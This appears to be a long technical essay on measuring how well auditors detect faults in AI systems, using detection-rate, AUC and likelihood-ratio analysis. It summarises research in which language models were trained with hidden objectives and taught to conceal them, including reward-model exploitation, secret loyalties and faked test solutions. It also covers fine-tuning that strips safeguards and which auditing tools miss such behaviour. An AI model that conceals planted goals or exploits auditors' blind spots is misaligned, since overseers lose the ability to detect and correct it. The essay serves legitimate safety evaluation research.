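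Both observers have an AUC of 0.70. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first detects 43% of violators and the second 8%. The second is much better at clearing systems, because it can pass 40% of the compliant ones without passing any violators.

One alternative is to measure the area under only the relevant part of the curve, between two chosen false-alarm rates. Dividing this partial area by the width of the range gives an average detection rate. For false-alarm rates between 0 and 5%, the first auditor averages 41.5% and the second about 4%. In the running example, the auditor who counts failures averages 57% up to a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the chosen range, so researchers who choose the range after seeing the curves can often determine which auditor scores higher.

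Lu and colleagues raise two further problems with the AUC. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor who gives violators a 51% probability of violation and compliant systems 49% gets the same perfect AUC as one who gives 99% and 1%. It also can't increase once the separation is perfect, even if the evidence gets stronger. Lu and colleagues propose measuring how much the data reduce uncertainty about the answer for a particular type of observer. This measure rewards well-judged confidence and extends easily to tasks with more than two possible verdicts.

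Expected cost brings in the consequences directly. If π is the share of violators, the expected cost per system is

π × (1 − detection rate) × C_miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × C_false

where C_miss is the cost of passing a violator and C_false is the cost of flagging a compliant system. The cheapest policy is to flag a system when

Λ > [(1 − π)/π] × [C_false/C_miss]

If 5% of assistants are violators and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, Λ has to exceed 19 to justify flagging an assistant, which takes 7 failures in 200. The 5-failure rule would then do worse than passing every assistant untested, because it makes 63 errors per 1,000 assistants and passing them all makes 50. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Λ only has to exceed 1.9, and the 5-failure rule is the best available.

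Critics object that nobody knows how bad each kind of error is or how common violators are. Barrett and colleagues answer that a comparison may not need exact values, since one can start with reasonable ones and vary them to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose the two auditors with an AUC of 0.70 examine 1,000 systems, 50 of them violators. The first can avoid all false alarms but then misses 30 violators, and the second can catch every violator but then raises 570 false alarms. The first is the better choice as long as a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who puts that ratio at 5 and a provider who puts it at 2 would therefore both choose the first auditor.

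## How well do AI auditors score when the answer is known?

To measure how often an auditor is right, researchers need systems whose faults they already know. They usually train a language model to have a particular fault, give this "planted-behaviour model" to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' reports with the truth.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a blind auditing game in which one team planted a fault and four teams looked for it. The fault was an objective to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when the rating is a mistake. A reward model is a program that imitates human raters by scoring a chatbot's replies during training.

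The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes it had never practised on, so it had probably learned the general objective of exploiting reward models' mistakes rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit its reasons.

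After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed the auditing teams one of the model's odd habits and asked them to identify its cause and any other bad behaviour with the same cause. To win, a team had to report that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list those errors. Three of the four teams won. The best team found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

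The losing team was the only one without access to the training data. The winning teams all found the small part of the data that described the 52 mistakes, and could then read the list or ask the model for it. Auditors of a closed system normally have neither the data nor the weights, so their position is closer to the losing team's.

Queries alone produced clues. Auditors who chatted with the model noticed many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When auditors wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. It also disclosed what it had been trained to hide when researchers made it write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained it to hide this only when writing as the assistant. These clues point towards the cause, but the one team without the training data didn't identify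 it.

The game is weaker evidence for the value of examining a model's internals than it first appeared. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for similar text located the same documents equally well. The autoencoder did help explain why the model had put chocolate in an omelette, a harder question for which the text search returned only recipes.

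Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The same teams can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

### AuditBench

An automated auditor can start every audit with no memory of the last, so researchers can score it thousands of times. One of the agents (language models that use tools over many steps) in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 behaviours.

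Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect.

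Every model started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had come to light.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, when asked, the resulting models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts if trained on documents and 9% if trained on transcripts. They therefore used two methods to train each model to conceal its behaviour. In the weaker method, the model imitates replies from which another model has removed any admission. The stronger method also uses the original admissions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting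 them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tell it that the model it is investigating has a planted behaviour and let it work until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then reduces its findings to at most ten predictions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with a description of the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any prediction captures the core pattern. Vague predictions don't count, but a run can succeed even if the other nine predictions are wrong. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 runs.

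One set consists of ordinary chat, which the researchers compare to what most commercial APIs offer. Each of the others adds one tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of a reply, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text outside any conversation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
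| Scaffolded text completion | Another model writes 20 or 100 varied texts to continue, and the tool returns all the results | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The same, for the start of replies | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads 50 earlier conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
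| Prefill steering, sparse autoencoder, logit lens or activation oracle | The tool alters the activations in another way, or translates them into features, words or descriptions | Each below 51.6% |

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment. On the second group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

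The difference is even larger for the best tool, scaffolded text completion. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. Nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like those whose faults arose by accident.

### Why the query-based tools did best

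The three best tools need only inputs and outputs, yet the same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write each prompt itself. The agent often didn't use them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. The scaffolded versions send many varied prompts at once, so they are more likely to trigger a behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances.

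For example, ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, because the agent had no reason to claim to be one. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent made the same claim and saw that the model treated it differently. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

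The internal tools did help with another behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. For the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

This doesn't establish that queries contain more information than activations. The 25,000-token budget excludes the tools' output, so a scaffolded tool can send hundreds of prompts without using it up, while the autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle always read activations from the same 50 general prompts. Text completion also resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, which probably explains why it works so well on them. AuditBench's tools don't include access to the training data, which was the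 decisive evidence in the earlier game.

The provider of a closed system may also disallow the most successful techniques, text completion and user sampling, because they require control over the model's input format, which a chat service normally fixes. If the auditor can only chat, the relevant success rate is 35.5%. Giving an auditor control over the format would reveal far less than sharing the model's activations, so it would be sensible to negotiate for it.

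### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools supply good evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To test each tool without the agent, they collected its output with a fixed procedure, gave all of it to a language model in one prompt and asked for ten predictions. Tools that did well on this test didn't always raise the agent's success rate. In task-based evaluation, an observer that doesn't use all the information in the data is called inefficient.

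One cause is that agents neglect a tool, and another is that the tool distracts them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, so agents followed false leads.

Agents also misread the evidence they had. One planted behaviour makes the model much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming tests, but the agents asked general coding questions instead of checking whether the model was faking its solutions.

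Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only investigator in these experiments, so the tool rankings partly reflect how well that one agent could use the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents. They developed some of the tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may slightly inflate those tools' scores.

Models with planted behaviours can also have unintended quirks. The researchers found that some models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. A bug had put user messages among the replies that those models learned to imitate. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. If an auditor had been deciding which models were faulty, it could have scored well by spotting the invented messages.

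### A detection rate without a false-alarm rate

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told there is one to find. The benchmark therefore measures a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate. It would not penalise an auditor for reporting a serious fault in every model. Wrong predictions are also hard to count as false alarms, because Llama may have had some of the predicted quirks before the researchers trained it.

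Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, included harmless cases. Some providers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove its safeguards. The researchers gave an agent eight models that had lost their safeguards in this way and five that customers might have trained for legitimate purposes. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers then varied the score that triggers a flag:

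| What the auditor could use | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after training | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The customer's training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Queries, training data and a test that the auditor could adapt | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

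With queries alone, the auditor did little better than guessing. Many of the harmful models looked safe unless someone asked in a particular way, and the auditor needed the training data to work out how to ask. AuditBench's seemingly opposite result came from a different setup, in which the agent knew that every model had a fault and the alternative to queries was activations, not training data.

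The last set of tools has a lower AUC than the two rows above it, but the highest detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a provider with many honest customers, detection at a low false-alarm rate matters more than AUC.

The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing a single false alarm. The five harmless models were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. If the threshold is raised enough to avoid that one, the detection rate drops to 6.2%. Because the 100 audits cover only five models, they are also weak evidence of how the auditor would treat a sixth. Egler and colleagues add that legitimate training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, in which case a flag on a "harmless" model may reflect a real weakness.

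### What counts as a correct answer

Whether such a flag is an error depends on whether the auditor is meant to detect bad intentions or bad behaviour. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) shows that a choice like this can change which auditor appears better.

The experiment used 720 replies from three language models. Half came from models instructed to be sycophantic, encourage dependence or invent memories, and half from models told to be honest. Each reply has two labels. "Exposure" records whether the model had the bad instructions, and "manifestation" records whether the reply displays the bad trait. The labels differ because only 61.4% of the replies written under bad instructions displayed the trait.

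Shin compared a small auditor of 146 million parameters with a frontier model acting as judge, both working from the text of the replies. The small auditor had a higher AUC than the frontier model on exposure (0.804 against 0.718) but a lower one on manifestation (0.690 against 0.811).

The reversal owes a good deal to the form of the answers. The small auditor gave each reply a graded score, while the judge answered only yes or no. The judge's question was also about manifestation, even when Shin marked its answers against exposure. Shin therefore repeated the comparison with matching formats, and in the graded version asked the judge the right question for each label:

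| Form of the answers | Exposure: small auditor / judge | Manifestation: small auditor / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores / yes or no | 0.804 / 0.718 | 0.690 / 0.811 |
| Graded scores from both | 0.804 / 0.834 | 0.690 / 0.958 |
| Yes or no from both | 0.736 / 0.718 | 0.660 / 0.811 |

When the formats match, the two auditors are statistically indistinguishable on exposure, and the judge is clearly better on manifestation. A fair comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that a tiny auditor beat a frontier model. But in all three rows, changing the label shifts the gap between the auditors by roughly 0.2, and every 95% interval for that shift excludes zero.

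Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an auditor answers yes or no and always judges correctly whether a reply displays the trait. By Shin's labels, it would say yes to 221 of the 360 replies written under bad instructions and to 4 of the other 360. If it were scored on exposure to bad instructions instead, its detection rate would be 61% and its AUC only 0.80.

The results for manifestation are provisional. A single automatic judge assigned those labels, so the frontier judge may have scored well partly because the two models are similar. The small auditor had also been trained on labelled replies from two of the three language models before Shin tested it on the third, while the frontier judge had no such training.

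Shin also combined the two auditors. Counting a reply as bad if either auditor flags it raises the detection rate for manifestation from 72% with the judge alone to 88%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25%. At that rate, if 1% of an assistant's replies were bad, about 97% of the flags would be wrong. Requiring both auditors to flag a reply lowers the detection rate to 51%, with no false alarms among 495 good replies.

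In the running example, manifestation is the right target because the provider has declared how often the assistant's replies fail. If the provider had instead declared that its system prompt never tells the assistant to flatter users, the right target would be exposure. Readers can't tell from an auditor's published AUC for "detecting sycophancy" how good the auditor would be at either check unless the definition is published too.

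### The auditor's own instructions

An automated auditor's findings also depend on what its operators give it to read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, a target model responds, and judge models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. They used two auditors and two targets, with 20 audits for nearly every combination.

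In some audits, they gave the auditor a real software project to make its scenarios more realistic. In others, they gave it transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark. The clearest effect was on reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The table gives average scores:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Software project | Benchmark transcripts |
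|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25 (95% interval 12 to 49), and the software project multiplied them by 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52). Scores also depend on the auditor. With nothing extra to read, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 1.7 when auditing Grok 4.5, while Grok 4.5 averages 4.8 when auditing itself.

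The auditors seem to have learned little from the transcripts. When Slater and colleagues gave them only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, most of the increase remained. The abstract explains what the benchmark measures, which may have given the auditors ideas for scenarios. With another team's scenarios for the same behaviour, the transcripts had no clear effect, but a library of software projects still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

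Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. The data on harmful compliance were incomplete because GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked it from running those audits unless it had the software project, so the researchers had to leave it out of the analysis.

Unlike the other experiments, this one had no planted behaviour and no known answer. The software project may have lowered the scores by limiting the scenarios the auditor thought of, in which case the audits missed real faults. Or it may have made the tasks more realistic, and the target may cheat less when they are. The study shows that the score can change several-fold while the target stays the same, but not which score is nearest the truth.

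A declared failure rate avoids this particular problem because the parties fix the pool of requests in advance.

### Searching for faults and checking claims

The blind auditing game and AuditBench score open-ended search, where auditors have to work out what is wrong and the hardest part is often thinking of the right hypothesis. A declaration gives the auditor that hypothesis. An agent that finds a secret loyalty in a third of its attempts might do far better if asked whether the model favours Russia, but AuditBench hasn't measured that.

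The experiments with yes-or-no answers are closer to checking a claim. Egler and colleagues' auditor had to decide whether a model was harmful, but it relied on data that outsiders rarely see. Shin's results apply to grading individual replies, which nearly every audit of a failure rate involves. A further result from Anthropic also applies to this grading. The company's agent for building tests of a specified behaviour produced tests that measured what they should in 88% of cases.

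AuditBench's models could give auditors both violators and compliant systems to judge, without much new training. A researcher could declare, for each of the 56 models, that it has none of the 14 behaviours, counting each behaviour as a separate declaration. That makes 784 declarations, of which 56 are false and up to 728 are true. Some behaviours overlap, such as flattery and encouraging emotional attachment, so the researcher would have to check the supposedly true declarations first. Each model would also appear in 14 declarations, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. With independent systems, an auditor would have to clear 59 compliant ones without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 5%.

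Even this would test only whether a behaviour is present. To score auditors on the assistant's 1% limit, researchers would need some models with known failure rates above it and some below. AuditBench measures the strength of each planted behaviour on 50 scenarios designed to provoke it. That is enough to confirm that the behaviour exists, but 50 random requests would be too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. Researchers would have to test their own models on thousands of requests before they knew the failure rates well enough to score an auditor.

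## What does the score mean when the auditor's model of the system is uncertain?

The ideal observer compares how probable the evidence would be if the system were a violator with how probable it would be if the system were compliant. An auditor of a closed system can only guess at both probabilities, because they depend on how often violators fail, which kinds of request they fail on, and how close compliant systems are to the limit.

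The auditor's model of the system can be flawed in several ways. It may have the right form but an unknown parameter, such as the failure rate of systems that violate the declared property. It may have the wrong form, for example if it treats failures as independent when they come in clusters. Or the ensemble, the set of systems on which researchers scored the auditor, may differ from the systems the auditor meets in practice.

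### Violators of unknown size

The declaration is false whether the assistant fails on 1.1% of requests or on 30%. A hypothesis that covers many possible values like this is called composite. To calculate a detection rate, somebody has to choose among these values. The table shows how the choice affects the score of an auditor who flags an assistant at 5 or more failures in 200 requests. The compliant assistants all fail on 1% of requests.

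| Failure rates of the violators | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.5% | 18% | 0.67 |
| All 3% | 72% | 0.93 |
| All 5% | 97% | 0.99 |
| A third each at 1.5%, 3% and 5% | 63% | 0.86 |
| 80% at 1.5%, 15% at 3%, 5% at 5% | 30% | 0.72 |

An auditor who advertises a detection rate of 63% has therefore assumed a particular mix of violators. The mix in the last row may be more realistic than equal shares, because providers who test their own products tend to find and fix the gross violations.

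The choice of mix doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. It also doesn't affect which rule is best, because counting failures is best for violators of any size. Statisticians call such a rule uniformly most powerful.

The mix of failure rates that a regulator assumes for violators affects how strong the evidence from a result is. Five failures in 200 requests are 4.5 times as probable at a failure rate of 3% as at 1%, and 2.8 times as probable at 1.5%. At 5%, they are about as probable as at 1%, because a system with that rate would usually fail about ten times. A regulator who believed that violators always fail on 5% of requests should therefore learn almost nothing from exactly five failures.

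### Averaging over the unknowns

The auditor can average the likelihood ratios for the possible failure rates, giving each rate a weight, called a prior, that reflects how common it is among violators. If the three rates have equal weight, the likelihood ratio for five failures is the average of 2.8, 4.5 and 1.0, or about 2.8.

The same method works for any nuisance parameter. Let γ stand for everything that affects the data but isn't part of the question. The ideal observer's likelihood ratio becomes

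Λ(g) = ∫ pr(g | γ, H₁) pr(γ | H₁) dγ / ∫ pr(g | γ, H₀) pr(γ | H₀) dγ

where g is the data, H₁ is violation and H₀ is compliance. Each integral is an average of the probability of the data over the possible values of γ, weighted by the prior.

Suppose again that the auditor sends 10 requests on each of 20 topics, and that a violator fails on 41% of requests in one unknown topic and on 1% elsewhere. Here γ is the faulty topic. The auditor calculates the likelihood ratio assuming each topic in turn is the faulty one, then averages the 20 results. Three failures in a single topic give an average of about 92, which is strong evidence of a violation. Three failures in three different topics give about 0.06, which is fairly strong evidence of compliance.

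An auditor who assumed that the fault was in medicine would look only at the ten medical requests. This works very well when the fault is there, but 19 in 20 violators have their fault elsewhere, so the auditor's overall AUC is 0.52.

### An observer for arms inspections

Arms control inspectors face a similar problem when a country declares that an item is a certain kind of nuclear weapon component, and they have to check the claim without learning the design. MacGahan, Kupinski and colleagues (2016), in *Development of an Ideal Observer that Incorporates Nuisance Parameters*, built an observer for this task and tested it on simulated gamma-ray measurements. The observer had to tell apart two plutonium objects, one shielded with depleted uranium and the other with highly enriched uranium. It updates a likelihood ratio after each detected particle, then discards that particle's data to avoid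 building up an image of the object.

When the observer knew which way the object was facing, it reached an AUC of 0.9 after 45 particles from the object if there was almost no background radiation, and after 180 with a realistic background. The researchers then made orientation a nuisance parameter with 60 equally likely values and compared three observers on objects in random orientations:

- The first assumed a single orientation that was unlike most of the others. It did worse than guessing.
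- The second assumed a single orientation that was typical of most. It did fairly well.
- The third averaged over all 60 orientations, as in the formula above. It did best.

An observer does worse than guessing if it tends to give the higher score to the wrong object. This can happen because turning an object changes the number and energy of the particles that reach the detector, and the observer treats that change as a difference in shielding. The first observer was excellent on the orientation it assumed, so a test using only that orientation would have given it a high score.

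The second observer's result is a reason not to dismiss simple models, but that observer did well only because its assumption happened to be typical. An auditor of a closed system usually can't check whether its own assumption is typical.

Averaging also needs the right prior. MacGahan and colleagues warn that performance will fall if the real distribution of orientations differs from the assumed one. In practice, the host country would have to measure its own items under many conditions to supply the distributions, so the inspected party would be helping to build the inspector's model. A provider who told the auditor how its assistant tends to fail would likewise be helping to build the auditor's model. The experiments also favoured the method because the test data followed the assumed prior and only one kind of nuisance varied at a time, except in a study that varied both the background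 and the source's strength.

### Testing without a model of violators

MacGahan and colleagues argue that choosing between two known objects is poorly suited to treaty verification, because an inspector may not know what a cheat would substitute. They propose studying tests that use only a model of the genuine item.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a test of this kind on aluminium and steel objects. The detectors record counts at seven positions, and a valid object should give the same expected count at each one. The test statistic adds up the squared differences from that count, each divided by its expected variance. The p-value is the chance that a valid object would deviate at least as much as the tested object did.

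The valid object had a p-value of 0.47. Three of the four spoofs had p-values of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less, but the fourth had a p-value of 0.013. An inspector who capped false alarms at 5% would have caught all four, while one who capped them at 1% would have missed the fourth. The inspector can set the false-alarm rate without assuming how someone might cheat, but must specify which spoofs to expect before stating a detection rate.

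This approach also requires a precise description of compliance. An object can match a template, but the assistant's declaration allows any failure rate up to 1% and any pattern of failures, so an auditor who flagged every assistant that behaved differently from a reference copy would also flag harmless updates.

### Planning for the worst case

An auditor who doesn't trust any prior can instead report the lowest detection rate across all violators. For the assistant, that rate is about 5%, because some violators fail on barely more than 1% of requests. If the parties care only about failure rates of 2% or more, the lowest detection rate rises to 37%.

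Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as nuclear plant protection systems, apply worst-case reasoning to the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an assessor who can justify only a few broad beliefs, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable conclusion.

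Suppose an auditor is 90% confident that the assistant complies but makes no further assumptions about its failure rate. The assistant then handles 200 requests without a failure. In the worst case, every compliant assistant fails on exactly 1% of requests and every violator fails slightly more often. The clean run is then almost equally probable for both, so the auditor's confidence stays at about 90%.

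The auditor can reach a higher worst-case confidence by justifying more detailed beliefs. If the 90% consists of a 50% probability that the failure rate is at most 0.2% and a 40% probability that it lies between 0.2% and 1%, the same clean run raises the worst-case confidence to about 97%. Salako and Muhammad show that as the beliefs become more detailed, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. But the extra beliefs need evidence, such as the software's record elsewhere or the quality of its development, and a closed provider may not share it.

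The worst prior also depends on the claim. If the auditor with the original 90% belief is estimating the chance that the next request fails, the worst prior gives violators a failure rate of about 1.5%. Violators with rates closer to 1% would add less to the expected failure rate, and those with much higher rates would rarely get through 200 requests without a failure. Under this prior, the next request has a 1.02% chance of failing.

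Reusing that prior to judge whether the assistant complies would be a mistake, because it gives a probability of 96% when the true worst case is 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns more generally that no single prior is the worst case for every question, and that using the wrong one always errs towards unjustified optimism. An auditor who reports a "conservative" figure should therefore say which claim it is conservative about.

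### Reporting a curve

The auditor can avoid choosing a prior or a worst case by reporting the detection rate at each violation size, as in the first three rows of the table above. Readers can then decide how much each size matters to them. A regulator worried about slight violations will look at the 18%, and a hospital that wants to avoid a disastrous product will look at the 97%.

A curve suits the assistant because a single number describes how bad a violation is. Hidden behaviours differ in many respects. AuditBench's success rates, for example, depend on the behaviour, the training method and the tools, so AuditBench can report rates only for the combinations it tested. A user still has to guess which of those a real system resembles.

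For the assistant, I would put the curve first and treat any average as a supplement, with its weights stated.

### A model of the wrong form

Averaging and worst-case analysis cover only the possibilities that the auditor's model includes. Gifford (2026), in *Likelihood ratio for a binary Bayesian classifier under a noise-exclusion model*, notes that researchers often know ideal observers only approximately, and treats a likelihood ratio built on approximate distributions as one form of observer inefficiency. The approximation may come from badly estimated parameters or from leaving something out of the model, commonly the correlation between measurements.

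In the earlier example, a grader's strictness raises two scores at once. An auditor who thinks the scores are independent ignores the score for non-medical mistakes. That auditor's efficiency is 75%, so it needs a third more data to do as well as the best observer.

A wrong model can also make the reported error rates false. For example, an auditor who counts paraphrases as independent requests will report a false-alarm rate that is too low. An inefficient auditor with accurate error rates is less dangerous, because users know how often it errs. Salako and Muhammad make a similar point about their own method, which assumes independent failures. They cite earlier work that allowed for correlation and found that small departures from independence can have a significant impact.

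The auditor's idea of how failures are distributed matters as well. Consider violators that fail on 3% of all requests, and two rules for 10 requests on each of 20 topics:

| Rule | Failures concentrated in one topic | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at 5 or more failures overall | 76% detected | 72% detected |
| Flag at 3 or more failures in any one topic | 85% detected | 5% detected |

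The second rule does better on the violators it was designed for but misses nearly all the others. The first is safer for an auditor who doesn't know which pattern to expect. An auditor could also average the likelihoods over both patterns, treating the form of the model as one more nuisance parameter, but that helps only with patterns the auditor has thought of.

### Lies of a different kind

Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie-detection experiment shows how much a score can depend on the ensemble. They trained probes on models instructed to deceive users about simple facts, then tested them, without retraining, on lies that arose in other ways. In one setting, a model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer from the one it would normally give, and in a third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself.

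With 3,000 training transcripts and access to all six hidden layers, the AUC averaged 0.99 on the trained type of lie and 0.67 on the new types. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an auditor who allowed 5% false alarms would catch about 95% of the trained type and 15% of the new types.

The average conceals large differences. In each cell, the first figure is the AUC with text alone and the second is the AUC with full access:

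| New type of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a different answer | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.74 | no data |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.87 | no data |
| Misdescribes itself | 0.73 / 0.81 | no data | no data | 0.65 / 0.79 |

Several of these results are no better than guessing, and some are worse. The best result for Llama was on self-description, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. This fits Goyal and colleagues' suggestion that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

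With full access, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the probe's AUC on the type of lie it was trained on but slightly lowered its average AUC on new types, from 0.695 to 0.668. Across the hidden layers, more data helped in four of the eleven combinations of model and test set. The researchers think that a probe trained on more examples of one type of lie fits the peculiarities of that type more closely.

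Full access did better than text alone in all eight cells of the table, so the paper's conclusion that hidden layers don't seem to help with new lies is too pessimistic. However, adding hidden layers to word probabilities lowered the score in some cases. On lies where the model picks a different answer, the score for Llama was 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 when the probe could also read the hidden layers.

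Ordinary error bars would not have revealed the drop in AUC on new types. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new draws of the same kind of data, the AUC on the trained type had a standard deviation of only about 0.002. The drop on new types was more than a hundred times larger. Repeated draws from one ensemble measure only the sampling variation within it, so they can't show how the auditor would do on a different ensemble.

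Even the AUC of 0.67 may overstate the auditor's performance. It measures how well the scores separate lies from honest replies, assuming someone can choose a suitable threshold for the new cases, but a real auditor would have set the threshold on the old ones.

### When a perfect checker scores below a flawed one

A wrong mix of cases can also reverse the ranking of two auditors. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this for verifiers, programs that score whether an AI system's output meets a requirement.

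Suppose a reply succeeds only if it is both safe and correct, and a verifier is supposed to check safety alone. Researchers who have labels only for overall success might measure how well the verifier separates successful replies from failed ones. Some failed replies are unsafe, and the verifier should catch those. Others are safe but incorrect, and a perfect safety verifier gives them the same score as a successful reply. If q is the share of failures that are safe but incorrect, then

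pooled AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC for successes against unsafe replies, and A_cross is the AUC for successes against replies that are safe but incorrect. A perfect safety verifier has A_own = 1 and A_cross = ½, so its pooled AUC is 1 − q/2. As the system learns to avoid unsafe replies, q approaches 1 and the perfect verifier's score falls towards 0.5.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this in an engine-design task, where a verifier had to check whether designs were feasible. After training, 97% of the failed designs were feasible and failed for another reason:

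| Verifier | A_own | A_cross | Pooled AUC at q = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of feasibility | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| Learned verifier | 0.966 | 0.519 | 0.532 |

The learned verifier makes mistakes about feasibility but scores higher because it has picked up a little information about the other requirement. The ranking reverses when q exceeds

q* = Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross)

where Δ_own is the better checker's lead on its own failures and Δ_cross is the other's lead on the remaining ones. Here q* = 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64.

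The reversal does not always happen. In a test with school mathematics problems, a learned verifier of answer format had an A_cross below ½, so it never outscored the exact check. But the formula implies that the perfect verifier's score falls whenever q rises.

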